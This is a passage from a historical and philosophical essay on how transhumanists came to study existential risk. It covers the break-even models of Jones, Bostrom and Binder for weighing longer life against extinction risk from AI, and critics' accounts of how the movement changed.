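When Spencer Greenberg interviewed Ord for Clearer Thinking, he raised the view that people should deal with existing problems. The argument is that there is a great deal of suffering in the world, and that these problems are concrete and we can start making progress on them immediately.

Ord replied that existential risks are urgent as well. He agreed that building a utopia could wait, because its exact timing would not matter. But if a catastrophe threatens in the next thirty years, only people alive in those years can prevent it.

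But the same is true of poverty. A richer generation in 2100 cannot save a child who dies of malaria this year. Both problems are urgent in Ord's sense, so which should come first depends on how much is at stake and how much good extra work would do.

The stakes are high even for someone who counts only people now alive. Ord's estimate, which he described as a best guess, is a one in six risk over a century, or about 0.18% a year. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, that would average about 14 million deaths a year, given the world's population in 2020. If the risk is 1% a century, the average is under 800,000. So a person-affecting case for Ord's priorities depends heavily on his estimate.

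A donor also needs to know what a donation would change. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so a million dollars saves 200 people. A research grant of the same size would match that, counting only people now alive, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 39 million. A good project might easily do that, but nobody could check afterwards whether it had. The charity can at least count how many children received treatment and compare death rates.

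Ord sympathised with people who distrust arguments based on very small chances of very large benefits. He told Perry that he had always found the argument from enormous numbers of future people "a bit like a trick", although he couldn't say where it went wrong. He suggested thinking about humanity as a whole instead. If the present century is unusually dangerous, humanity should put a substantial share of its effort into getting through it, and some people will have to do that work. He also appealed to the harm a catastrophe would do to people alive at the time, and to a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. These reasons make existential risk important to people who reject Bostrom's calculation, but they don't clearly make it more important than poverty. For example, people could have a duty to pass on civilisation and an equally strong duty to those who have gained least from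 it.

Some work may serve both aims. Ord guessed that if everyone knew there would be no war between great powers in the next hundred years, total existential risk would fall by about a tenth, from around 16% to 14.5%. He expected a smaller reduction from removing most individual hazards. A campaigner for peace could therefore reduce existential risk while preventing deaths and poverty now. The effect of a malaria programme on extinction risk is harder to estimate.

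The most practical argument for giving to the poor is that money for existential risk can be hard to spend well. Ord said in 2021 that large foundations were having trouble finding good projects, and that he had little idea how anyone should spend ten billion dollars a year on the problem. If the best work on existential risk already had enough money, a donor could agree with Ord about humanity's priorities and still give the next thousand pounds to a health charity.

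## Ending ageing as a reason to accept risk from AI

In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom counted the deaths that a delay in life extension would cause. Twenty years later, people were making the same kind of calculation about AI. If advanced AI could cure ageing and most diseases, the deaths that occur while its developers wait count against waiting. Whether those deaths outweigh the danger of going ahead depends mainly on how long people could live, how fast safety research can reduce the risk, and whether the calculation includes future generations.

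### Andreessen and Amodei

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths a suppressed AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". He listed existential risk among the names for what he considered a decades-long campaign against technology. Max More had also called for speed in his reply to Bill Joy, but he wanted work on limiting a runaway AI. Andreessen counted the deaths from delay but not those AI might cause, so his argument works only for readers who already think the danger is close to zero.

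Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought this might end most diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150 years, after which something like de Grey's escape velocity might follow. But he also wrote that AI's risks stood in the way of this future.

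In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

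Amodei's two essays are compatible. Someone who expects AI to end most disease has a lot to lose if AI goes wrong, and may reasonably accept a delay that makes a cure more likely.

### The break-even risk

Suppose that someone can expect $L_0$ more years of life without advanced AI and $L_1$ years with it, but that the AI kills everyone at its launch with probability $p$. Launching it raises that person's life expectancy if

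$$(1-p)\,L_1 > L_0, \quad\text{so}\quad p < 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}.$$

If a person has 40 years left to live but would live 1,000 years if AI ended ageing, the break-even risk of death from AI is 96%, because a 4% chance of living 1,000 years also averages 40 years.

Few people would take that gamble, and refusing it needn't mean they misunderstand the arithmetic. Most of us would refuse a coin toss between doubling our remaining years and dying today. The formula also leaves out the option of building AI later. And the high figure depends on AI ending ageing, since ordinary medical progress would justify much less risk. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 remaining, the break-even risk would be 33%.

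In practice people can also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, and that 1% of people die each year from other causes. About 95.1% of them will survive a five-year delay. If the risk has by then fallen to $p'$, the delay has improved a person's chance of reaching the new era only if

$$0.99^5 \times (1-p') > 0.80, \quad\text{so}\quad p' < 0.159.$$

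The delay therefore has to cut the risk from 20% to below about 16%. (This leaves out the years people live during the delay, which are few compared with a thousand.) A one-year delay has to cut it by about 0.8 percentage points. Andreessen's conclusion follows if safety research lowers the risk by less than that, and Amodei's follows if it lowers the risk by more.

### Jones on wealth and longer life

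The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He said the risk figure was made up. He valued a year of life at about $250,000, an American estimate that is roughly six times average consumption.

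One more year of AI then gives people a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6%, so they should continue. But as they get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to money, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, and they should never start.

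How soon people should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

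The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is 2. If $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, well-being in Jones's model is

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c},$$

with death set at zero. An average American is already at 6, and infinite wealth would raise this only to 7. Someone who gambles for wealth is risking six units to win at most one.

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

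| $\gamma$ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, abundance justifies very little risk, while longer life justifies a good deal. Jones explained that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk because both are chances of dying, whereas extra wealth soon stops adding much to wellbeing. Of the transhumanists' old hopes, then, ending ageing is a far better reason to accept risk from AI than ending scarcity is.

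Doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk under the simple break-even formula, but Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year. When the death rate is added to this discount, each future year counts for 2% less than the one before without AI and 1.5% less with it. The break-even risk from longer life alone is therefore $1 - 1.5/2$, or 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

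One of Jones's results looks unfavourable to longtermists. When he nearly stopped discounting the future, with $\gamma$ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable existential risk fell from 7% to 3% if AI left mortality unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved mortality. In the second case, counting future people raised the acceptable risk to their existence because they would live longer too.

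I doubt many longtermists should be persuaded by this argument, because Jones assumed that nobody would ever halve the death rate without taking the gamble. If people would halve it a century later anyway, refusing the gamble means one century of shorter lives, and someone who cares about millions of years should accept hardly any risk to avoid that.

Jones noted that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to the model. He reported in August 2025 that an error had made his code miss the best choice in some cases, and that in the corrected version a pause is best for some values. By October 2025 Jones had turned to the question of how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, the subject of a paper listed in his slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

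### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the person-affecting view, which he had treated separately in *Astronomical Waste*. He was replying partly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because old age and disease will kill everyone now alive. He compared developing AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and that risk accumulates.

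He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, the break-even risk is 97%.

Bostrom next let people choose when to launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The launch date that gives people now alive the most years is

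$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or today, if the formula gives a negative number. The idea behind it is simple. People should wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the year's ordinary deaths cost. If a risk of 20% falls by a tenth each year, the first year removes two percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, that year also kills 2.5% of the people who would have survived the launch, and 2.5% of 80% is two points as well. Waiting barely pays, and the best delay is eight months.

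These are some of the delays in the version of the paper that Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

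Very slow safety work makes waiting pointless, and very fast work soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays fall in between.

The death rate of 2.5% a year is a weak point. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people die late in life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The best launch date depends on how many people are dying around that date, so a rate of about 1% is more realistic for the next decade or so. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula then gives a delay of about eight and a half years instead of eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and about 17 years instead of nine for an initial risk of 50%. These delays are still temporary, but they are long enough that a reader might draw a different conclusion from the table.

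When Bostrom assumed that people value each year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month delay grew to 2.6 years, because the centuries they stood to gain counted for less. When he also assumed that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the delay disappeared. A delay of about a year returned when he also assumed that people value extra years less the more they already have.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separated the time before anyone has AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do roughly what human minds can) from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expected safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is twenty years away, today's risk is 20%, and safety work before AGI cuts the risk by 5% a year. If people in that scenario could have AGI immediately,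 the best plan would be to take it and then pause for about sixteen months before using it widely. Bostrom summed up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

That advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom had to guess. It also depends on developers being willing to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom thought a developer with a lead over its rivals could use that time to work on safety, but he noted that any lead at present is only a few months.

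He also listed many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Better chips might accumulate during a pause and make the eventual advance more sudden, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He wrote that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. When critics on LessWrong objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he would not argue that it was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. So he was working out what follows from a view he thinks deserves some weight, and had not reversed his earlier ranking of existential risk.

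The paper also contains a good argument for curing ageing first. If treatments that do not need AGI were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90%, Bostrom thought it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Their risk of dying during the wait would be no greater than it is over ten years at present. Research on ageing would then help to protect humanity by removing one of the main reasons to hurry. This would be true only if the treatments came before AGI and the people in charge of AI were hurrying to save lives rather than to beat their competitors.

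### Future generations

If future generations count, humanity loses very little by delaying, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*, unless some other catastrophe strikes in the meantime. Binder (2021) compared the risk of such a catastrophe with the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. With an invented risk of 0.1% a year from other catastrophes, and an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity is most likely to survive if it waits about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%. For people now alive, the same yearly fall in AI risk justified a wait of eight and a half years.

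Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers who value their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might not always help. For example, if a technique halved the risk from 30% to 15%, a developer might launch then instead of waiting until the risk fell to 5%.

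On LessWrong, one critic argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's model, they would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The critic added that existing people care about humanity's future, since governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

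Both sides have a point, but the model depends on giving no weight at all to people who are not yet alive. Even a modest weight could matter, because there may be so many of them.

The model also does not distinguish between many deaths and the death of everyone. Bostrom wrote in a note that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the break-even formula gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would be appalled by the second, though it leaves survivors who could have children. Jones pointed out the same feature in his own model and thought people who see a difference might accept less risk.

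### Consent and unequal benefit

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out what the patient wants. People may want to live in a world they understand, or want their children to have happy lives, and a planner who counts only good years of life does not ask about these wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks.

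That works for surgery because each patient decides only for themselves, but nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence that may kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom attacked both Bostrom's paper and a recent essay by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A vote might give the majority's choice some legitimacy, but people who are dying now cannot opt out of a delay either.

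The old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year does best if the launch is today, while a healthy 20-year-old does best to wait for more than twenty years. Bostrom added that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. He rejected the opposite view, that someone who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

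Poorer people may also have more reason to accept the risk, because they would have less to lose and more to gain than richer people. In Jones's first model, with $\gamma$ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an American with average consumption of $40,000 should refuse to use the AI. Someone living on $20,000 should want to use it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

Both calculations assume that the benefits reach the people who need them. Bostrom left aside how the gains might be divided between countries, or between the developers and everyone else. If a poor person has no chance of getting the treatment and would not benefit from AI in any other way, $L_1$ equals $L_0$ and the break-even risk is zero. If that person has a one in ten chance of getting it, and would otherwise live 40 more years, $L_1$ is about 136 years and the break-even risk is 71%, compared with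 96% for someone certain to get it.

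## How participants, historians and critics explain the change

Jones and Bostrom weighed longer life directly against the risk of extinction in their calculations. Few early transhumanists had compared the two in print, so later writers have had to explain how a movement known for wanting longer lives also produced many of the people who study extinction. Participants tend to say their interest in extinction grew out of their interest in longer lives, while some critics think it was partly a way to make the interest in longer lives respectable.

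### What participants remember

No participant is known to have said that the movement meant to deal with ageing, scarcity and suffering before securing humanity's survival. Such a recollection may still turn up, because participants' memories are scattered across interviews, podcasts and old blogs. Anders Sandberg has talked about the connection between transhumanism and existential risk more than most, and his account suggests otherwise.

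In his written answers for the 2015 interview with the philosopher Antonio Diéguez, Sandberg admitted that it might seem odd for people known for wild optimism to worry so much about existential risk. But he thought the worry "follows naturally" from the optimism, and that protecting the future therefore "becomes a top priority". He made the same point in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on the Fermi Paradox, Transhumanism, and so much more* (2021), an article based on a podcast interview, where he said that if the future could be radically better, then by symmetry it could be radically worse.

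Sandberg already had this interest in 1998, when he helped to draft the Declaration and commented on Hanson's essay about the Great Filter. He spoke on friendly superintelligence in 2001. But "follows naturally" is too strong for the movement as a whole. His inference needs three premises: that the future could be very good, that people could lose it for good, and that what they do now affects the outcome. Esfandiary accepted the first but refused to call any tragedy irreversible. In 1996 Yudkowsky accepted the first but rejected the third, at least for AI, because he trusted any superintelligence to be good.

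Sandberg also told Hear This Idea that quite a lot of old-timers in the study of existential risk have links to transhumanism. That could be true even if few transhumanists cared about extinction. If, for example, forty people worked on existential risk in 2005 and twenty of them were transhumanists, those twenty would have made up half of the field but less than 1% of the World Transhumanist Association's 3,000 or so members.

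Two of Sandberg's remarks bear on whether early transhumanists put off existential risk until ageing, scarcity and suffering were solved, but neither shows that they did. In the 2021 interview, he admitted that early transhumanists were sometimes "woefully naive". His example was that some of them had expected digital currency to free people to live without governments, and he did not mention any neglect of extinction. The page for a podcast episode, Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg*, quotes him on a society with no scarcity, much greater well-being and very long lives. Those correspond to the three problems that supposedly came first, but he put them in no order and was describing what people have to look forward to, which is a reason to protect the future.

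When 80,000 Hours asked Anders Sandberg to rank life extension and existential risk, he said existential risk was probably more important overall (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*). He pays for life insurance that will cover freezing his body, because he thinks cryonics has a better than 5% chance of working, and he called survival of this kind an important priority for an individual. But he would not take money from existential risk to pay for longer lives. He thought money for ageing research should come from health budgets, which are spent mostly on the diseases that ageing causes. Sandberg had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for twelve years by then, so his answer is poor evidence of how he or anyone else ranked the two causes in 1995.

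### How far to trust these memories

In the same conversation, Sandberg said that brains store abstractions and rebuild the details later, so "you shouldn't trust your own memory very much". He thought court witnesses are compelling because they tell a story, even when it has little to do with what happened. He was talking about how much a very old brain could hold, but the warning also applies to his own account of the 1990s.

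Ough ran into the same difficulty with the story of Bostrom's dinner with James Martin. Bostrom insists that there was no single turning point, and Martin has died. The dinner makes a better story than a gradual change, and people often remember a slow change as a single event. Yudkowsky's account of a sudden realisation in late 2002 may also reduce a slower change to one moment.

People's later careers also affect what they have reason to remember. Someone who went on to study existential risk may remember having been worried all along, and someone who broke with the movement may remember it as more reckless than it was. People who lost interest, or who stayed in longevity research and never thought much about extinction, rarely get asked what they remember. If any early transhumanists did want to put off existential risk until ageing, scarcity and suffering were solved, they could well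 be among those who rarely get asked.

Sandberg reasoned from hope to fear, but Émile Torres remembers starting out critical of the technologies. Torres told R. U. Sirius in an interview about publishing a critique of transhumanism and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist". The main reason was a belief that nobody could stop the technologies, so it was better to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Drexler had rejected a ban for much the same reason.

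### The charge of neglecting the poor

Diéguez also asked Sandberg about the complaint that transhumanists neglect hunger, poverty and injustice. This complaint conflicts with the view that transhumanists put ending scarcity first, unless "ending scarcity" meant creating the general abundance that Drexler's assemblers were supposed to bring, which would do nothing for hungry people until it arrived.

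Sandberg replied that some transhumanists are libertarians who expect freedom and prosperity to help the poor most, others want redistribution, and some are simply selfish. He then argued that a society which spends everything on present problems will neglect important risks and miss opportunities. His example was the mobile phone, which in the early 1990s was little more than a toy for rich executives. Their purchases helped bring the price down, and phones later gave people in poor countries access to banking and information. He thought spending the same money on poverty at the time would have achieved far less.

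That may be true of phones, but Sandberg chose the example knowing how it had turned out. The executives were also buying something they wanted with their own money, not with money taken from a health programme. A donor choosing between malaria nets and a speculative technology has to guess which technologies will turn out like phones, and Sandberg conceded that not all do.

Sandberg also thought that slowing ageing would help economies, that cognitive enhancement would make people better at solving the world's problems, and that easing shortages could make societies more resilient. Ettinger had earlier hoped, similarly, that the cure would also reduce the danger. Sandberg saw this as a reason to work on both these improvements and existential risk, rather than to wait. In another answer, he said that many transhumanists see two ways of settling the deepest philosophical questions. Humanity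 could make sure it survives until people have answered them, perhaps for thousands of years, or it could create greater minds to help. The first puts survival before the answers, much as Ord later did.

### Did thinking about benefits reveal the dangers?

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. Transhumanists led the first, effective altruists and longtermists the second, and researchers influenced by disaster studies and environmental science the third. They date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. They say that people in the late 1990s who focused on the benefits of new technologies "gradually, and frightfully" came to see the harms, because the same inventions could produce both. Gene editing might reverse ageing, for instance, but it might also help someone make an unusually deadly germ.

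Transhumanists were already reading about nanotechnology and AI because they hoped for the benefits, which explains fairly well why they worried about replicators and hostile AI before most other people had heard of them. The explanation also fits Bill Joy, an outsider who became alarmed after reading Kurzweil.

Their date is too late, though, because Drexler described the benefits and the dangers together in 1986, and speakers at the Foresight Institute's 1989 conference discussed how to control replicators. More's 1996 version of the Extropian Principles is a bigger problem for their explanation. He had been writing about the benefits for eight years and had recommended Drexler's book to members, yet he mentioned doomsday only to mock people who predicted it. Thinking about the benefits gave people the information they needed to see the danger, but some of them had that information for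 years without recognising the danger.

Other people worried about human extinction before transhumanists did. Beard and Torres mention the scientists who opposed nuclear weapons and the philosopher John Somerville, who founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide in 1983. The moral argument goes back to the nineteenth century, when Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. The astronomer Carl Sagan later calculated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Neither argument depended on posthumans or space settlement. Beard and Torres add that the new field took its method from concerned scientists, who traced each kind of disaster back to its cause.

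They say Bostrom was original in treating all the threats together and in defining them by the loss of humanity's potential, which fits the documents well. But they also write that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2005, when he founded it in 2000. The error is small, but it makes it look as though Bostrom's paper came first and an organisation devoted to AI followed. In fact Yudkowsky had an institute, a plan for avoiding extinction and a long proposal for friendly AI before the paper appeared.

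### Did transhumanists adopt safety as a disguise?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp, gives a harsher explanation. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists kept the same aims, including superintelligent AI and space settlement, and changed only the justification, from excitement about technology to concern for safety. She calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's faults in advance so that later criticism does it less damage.

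Gleiberman's most useful document is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, another leading member of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed, which he thought would win them public support. Bostrom had similarly said in 1999 that conceding good points in the FAQ would leave transhumanists less vulnerable in debate. So Gleiberman is right that some transhumanists thought about how showing concern for safety would make them look.

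That doesn't explain where the concern came from, because the Declaration had mentioned extinction four years before Hughes wrote. Hughes's wording also suggests a different sort of safety, the kind a regulator checks when deciding whether a medicine is safe and effective for the patient. A movement could meet that standard without considering human extinction.

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan is even harder to explain as public relations. In it he put the survival of the species first, but he also told supporters to evade regulation and perhaps move the project to Australia or China, which someone trying to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish.

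Gleiberman also comes closest to stating the problems-first ordering. She writes that transhumanists expected superintelligent AI to "first solve mankind's most pressing problems", meaning poverty, climate change, illness and death, and then to merge with people and spread through the galaxy. But this is a critic's summary from 2023, and its second step is expansion, not making humanity safe. It also describes what transhumanists thought AI would do, not the order in which they wanted people to work on problems.

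The older passages she quotes are appeals for money and effort. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else, and presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that if people had to choose between feeding the starving and curing ageing, most of the effort should go into ageing because that would add more healthy years. He was ranking one present problem above another, and said nothing there about putting off work on extinction risk. Fundraising appeals can also be a poor guide to priorities. Yudkowsky had put human survival first two years before the institute's appeal, but a donor who saw only that appeal might have thought the purpose was to end disease and hunger.

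Gleiberman's claim that the agenda stayed much the same is stronger than her claim that it was later disguised. She counts building refuges, where some people could survive a catastrophe, among the aims that have hardly changed. Hanson recommended such refuges in 1998, and Yudkowsky wanted survival stations in 2000. But a refuge is a safety measure, so this example shows that survival was part of the agenda early on, not just a later cover for it.

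The image of a Trojan horse also implies that the work on poverty was a cover. Toby Ord wrote with Bostrom on human enhancement in 2006, three years before he helped found Giving What We Can, so the two circles overlapped from the start. But his own giving pledge would have been very expensive if it were only a cover. A private message from that time in which a founder described the poverty work as bait would support Gleiberman. Without one, it is simpler to suppose that Ord cared about both poverty and human enhancement.

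Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a broader case for continuity, treating transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a connected family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL. These movements do resemble one another, and several people in this history belonged to three or four of them. But grouping them under one label can obscure the disagreements most relevant to this question, such as whether to slow growth for the sake of survival, on which More and Hanson differed.

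Sandberg had answered one version of this criticism in 2021, two years before Gleiberman's paper. He said that transhumanists were among the few people willing to take superintelligence seriously, and that this led to useful research on AI safety, whatever one thinks of their starting point. He is right that an unusual origin does not make research worthless, but the origin still matters to anyone asking which futures the researchers left out.

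### Fuller's complaint that caution is out of character

Gleiberman thinks transhumanists adopted the language of safety without changing their aims. The sociologist Steve Fuller, a defender of transhumanism, thinks the concern for safety goes against its spirit. In his 2015 article for the IEET, he also asked where the cyborgs were, because Bostrom's warning about superintelligence depends on a sharp line between people and machines.

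Fuller preferred the attitude of Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who planned for the aftermath of nuclear war. In a second article for the IEET, in 2016, Fuller described a war that would kill a quarter to a half of the world's population. Kahn advised developing now whatever the survivors would need the day after. If the war never comes, people still have the inventions. Fuller credits the internet to this kind of planning.

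Fuller's advice makes sense only for disasters that leave survivors. His case therefore depends on the factual claim that people aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, but are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. Pearce believed something similar. Fuller calls extinction very unlikely and compares worrying about it to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of hell is so terrible that even a doubter has reason to believe in God. Bostrom put the chance of existential disaster at 25% or more, which is high enough to justify caution without an argument like Pascal's. If extinction is as unlikely as Fuller thinks, caution is a poor use of effort for anybody, and he doesn't need to call it un-transhumanist.

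Fuller's description fits part of the movement. The 1996 principles, the Proactionary Principle of 2004 and Andreessen's manifesto all treat restraint with suspicion. But More, who wrote the first two, also signed the 1998 Declaration and called for defences against hostile nanomachines. Some of the people most worried about extinction also planned as Kahn did, and their precautions involved a good deal of invention. Drexler proposed active shields, and Yudkowsky proposed a store of knowledge for the survivors of a nuclear war.

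### Whose values are in the definition?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the concept of existential risk for nearly the opposite reason. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that the usual definitions contain too much transhumanism. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" made up of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that people should in some situations choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future. They object that Bostrom's definitions put a fair and sustainable society with little new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

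Bostrom's definitions put the two outcomes in one category, but that does not make them equally bad, so the objection is a slightly unfair criticism of the definitions. It is a fair criticism of his Maxipok rule, which does treat the two outcomes alike.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that many people share these values. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians can be only a fraction of those. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that a small and unusual group should not decide alone which risks everybody runs. They want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from which futures are good.

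Their argument helps explain why transhumanists could accept the priority Bostrom gave to existential risk without giving up their hopes, but it explains much less about the years before 2002. Drexler and Yudkowsky had already worried about the end of all life on Earth, which people can object to without being transhumanists or utilitarians.

Bostrom and Ord have both given reasons to worry about extinction that do not depend on total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons show why people with other moral views should care about extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. That seems right, but it does not weaken the case for worrying about extinction.

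Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes transhumanist values, so even Ettinger's and Esfandiary's campaigns against ageing could count as work on existential risk. Anyone who accuses early transhumanists of sidelining the subject therefore also needs a definition without those values.

### Why the hope is so much older than the fear

In her doctoral thesis, *A history of transhumanism* (2018), the historian Elise Bohan traces ideas like those of the transhumanists from the Scientific Revolution to the modern movements. She concludes that these ideas have become basic features of the modern world and that people should take them very seriously. She later joined the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Griffith Review's author profile, *Elise Bohan*, so her history is sympathetic and written by someone close to several of its subjects.

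The wish to escape death is at least as old as the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, but the idea that humanity could die out from natural causes is much newer. Beard and Torres explain that most scientists did not believe any species could go extinct until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that mammoths and mastodons had. Many still thought of humans as separate from nature until Darwin, and religious accounts of the end of the world usually left some people alive, on Earth or in heaven. Apart from the eventual cooling of the universe, scientists did not agree on a realistic way for everyone to die until the second half of the twentieth century.

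For most of the history that Bohan covers, then, nobody could have put preventing extinction first. Ettinger does not have that excuse, because he published his book nine years after Russell and Einstein warned about hydrogen bombs. In the sequence from early hopes of longer life through Ettinger to Bostrom, ageing comes near the beginning and existential risk near the end, and readers may easily mistake the order in which the ideas appeared for an order of priority. This may partly explain the appeal of the claim that early transhumanists put off existential risk until other problems were solved.
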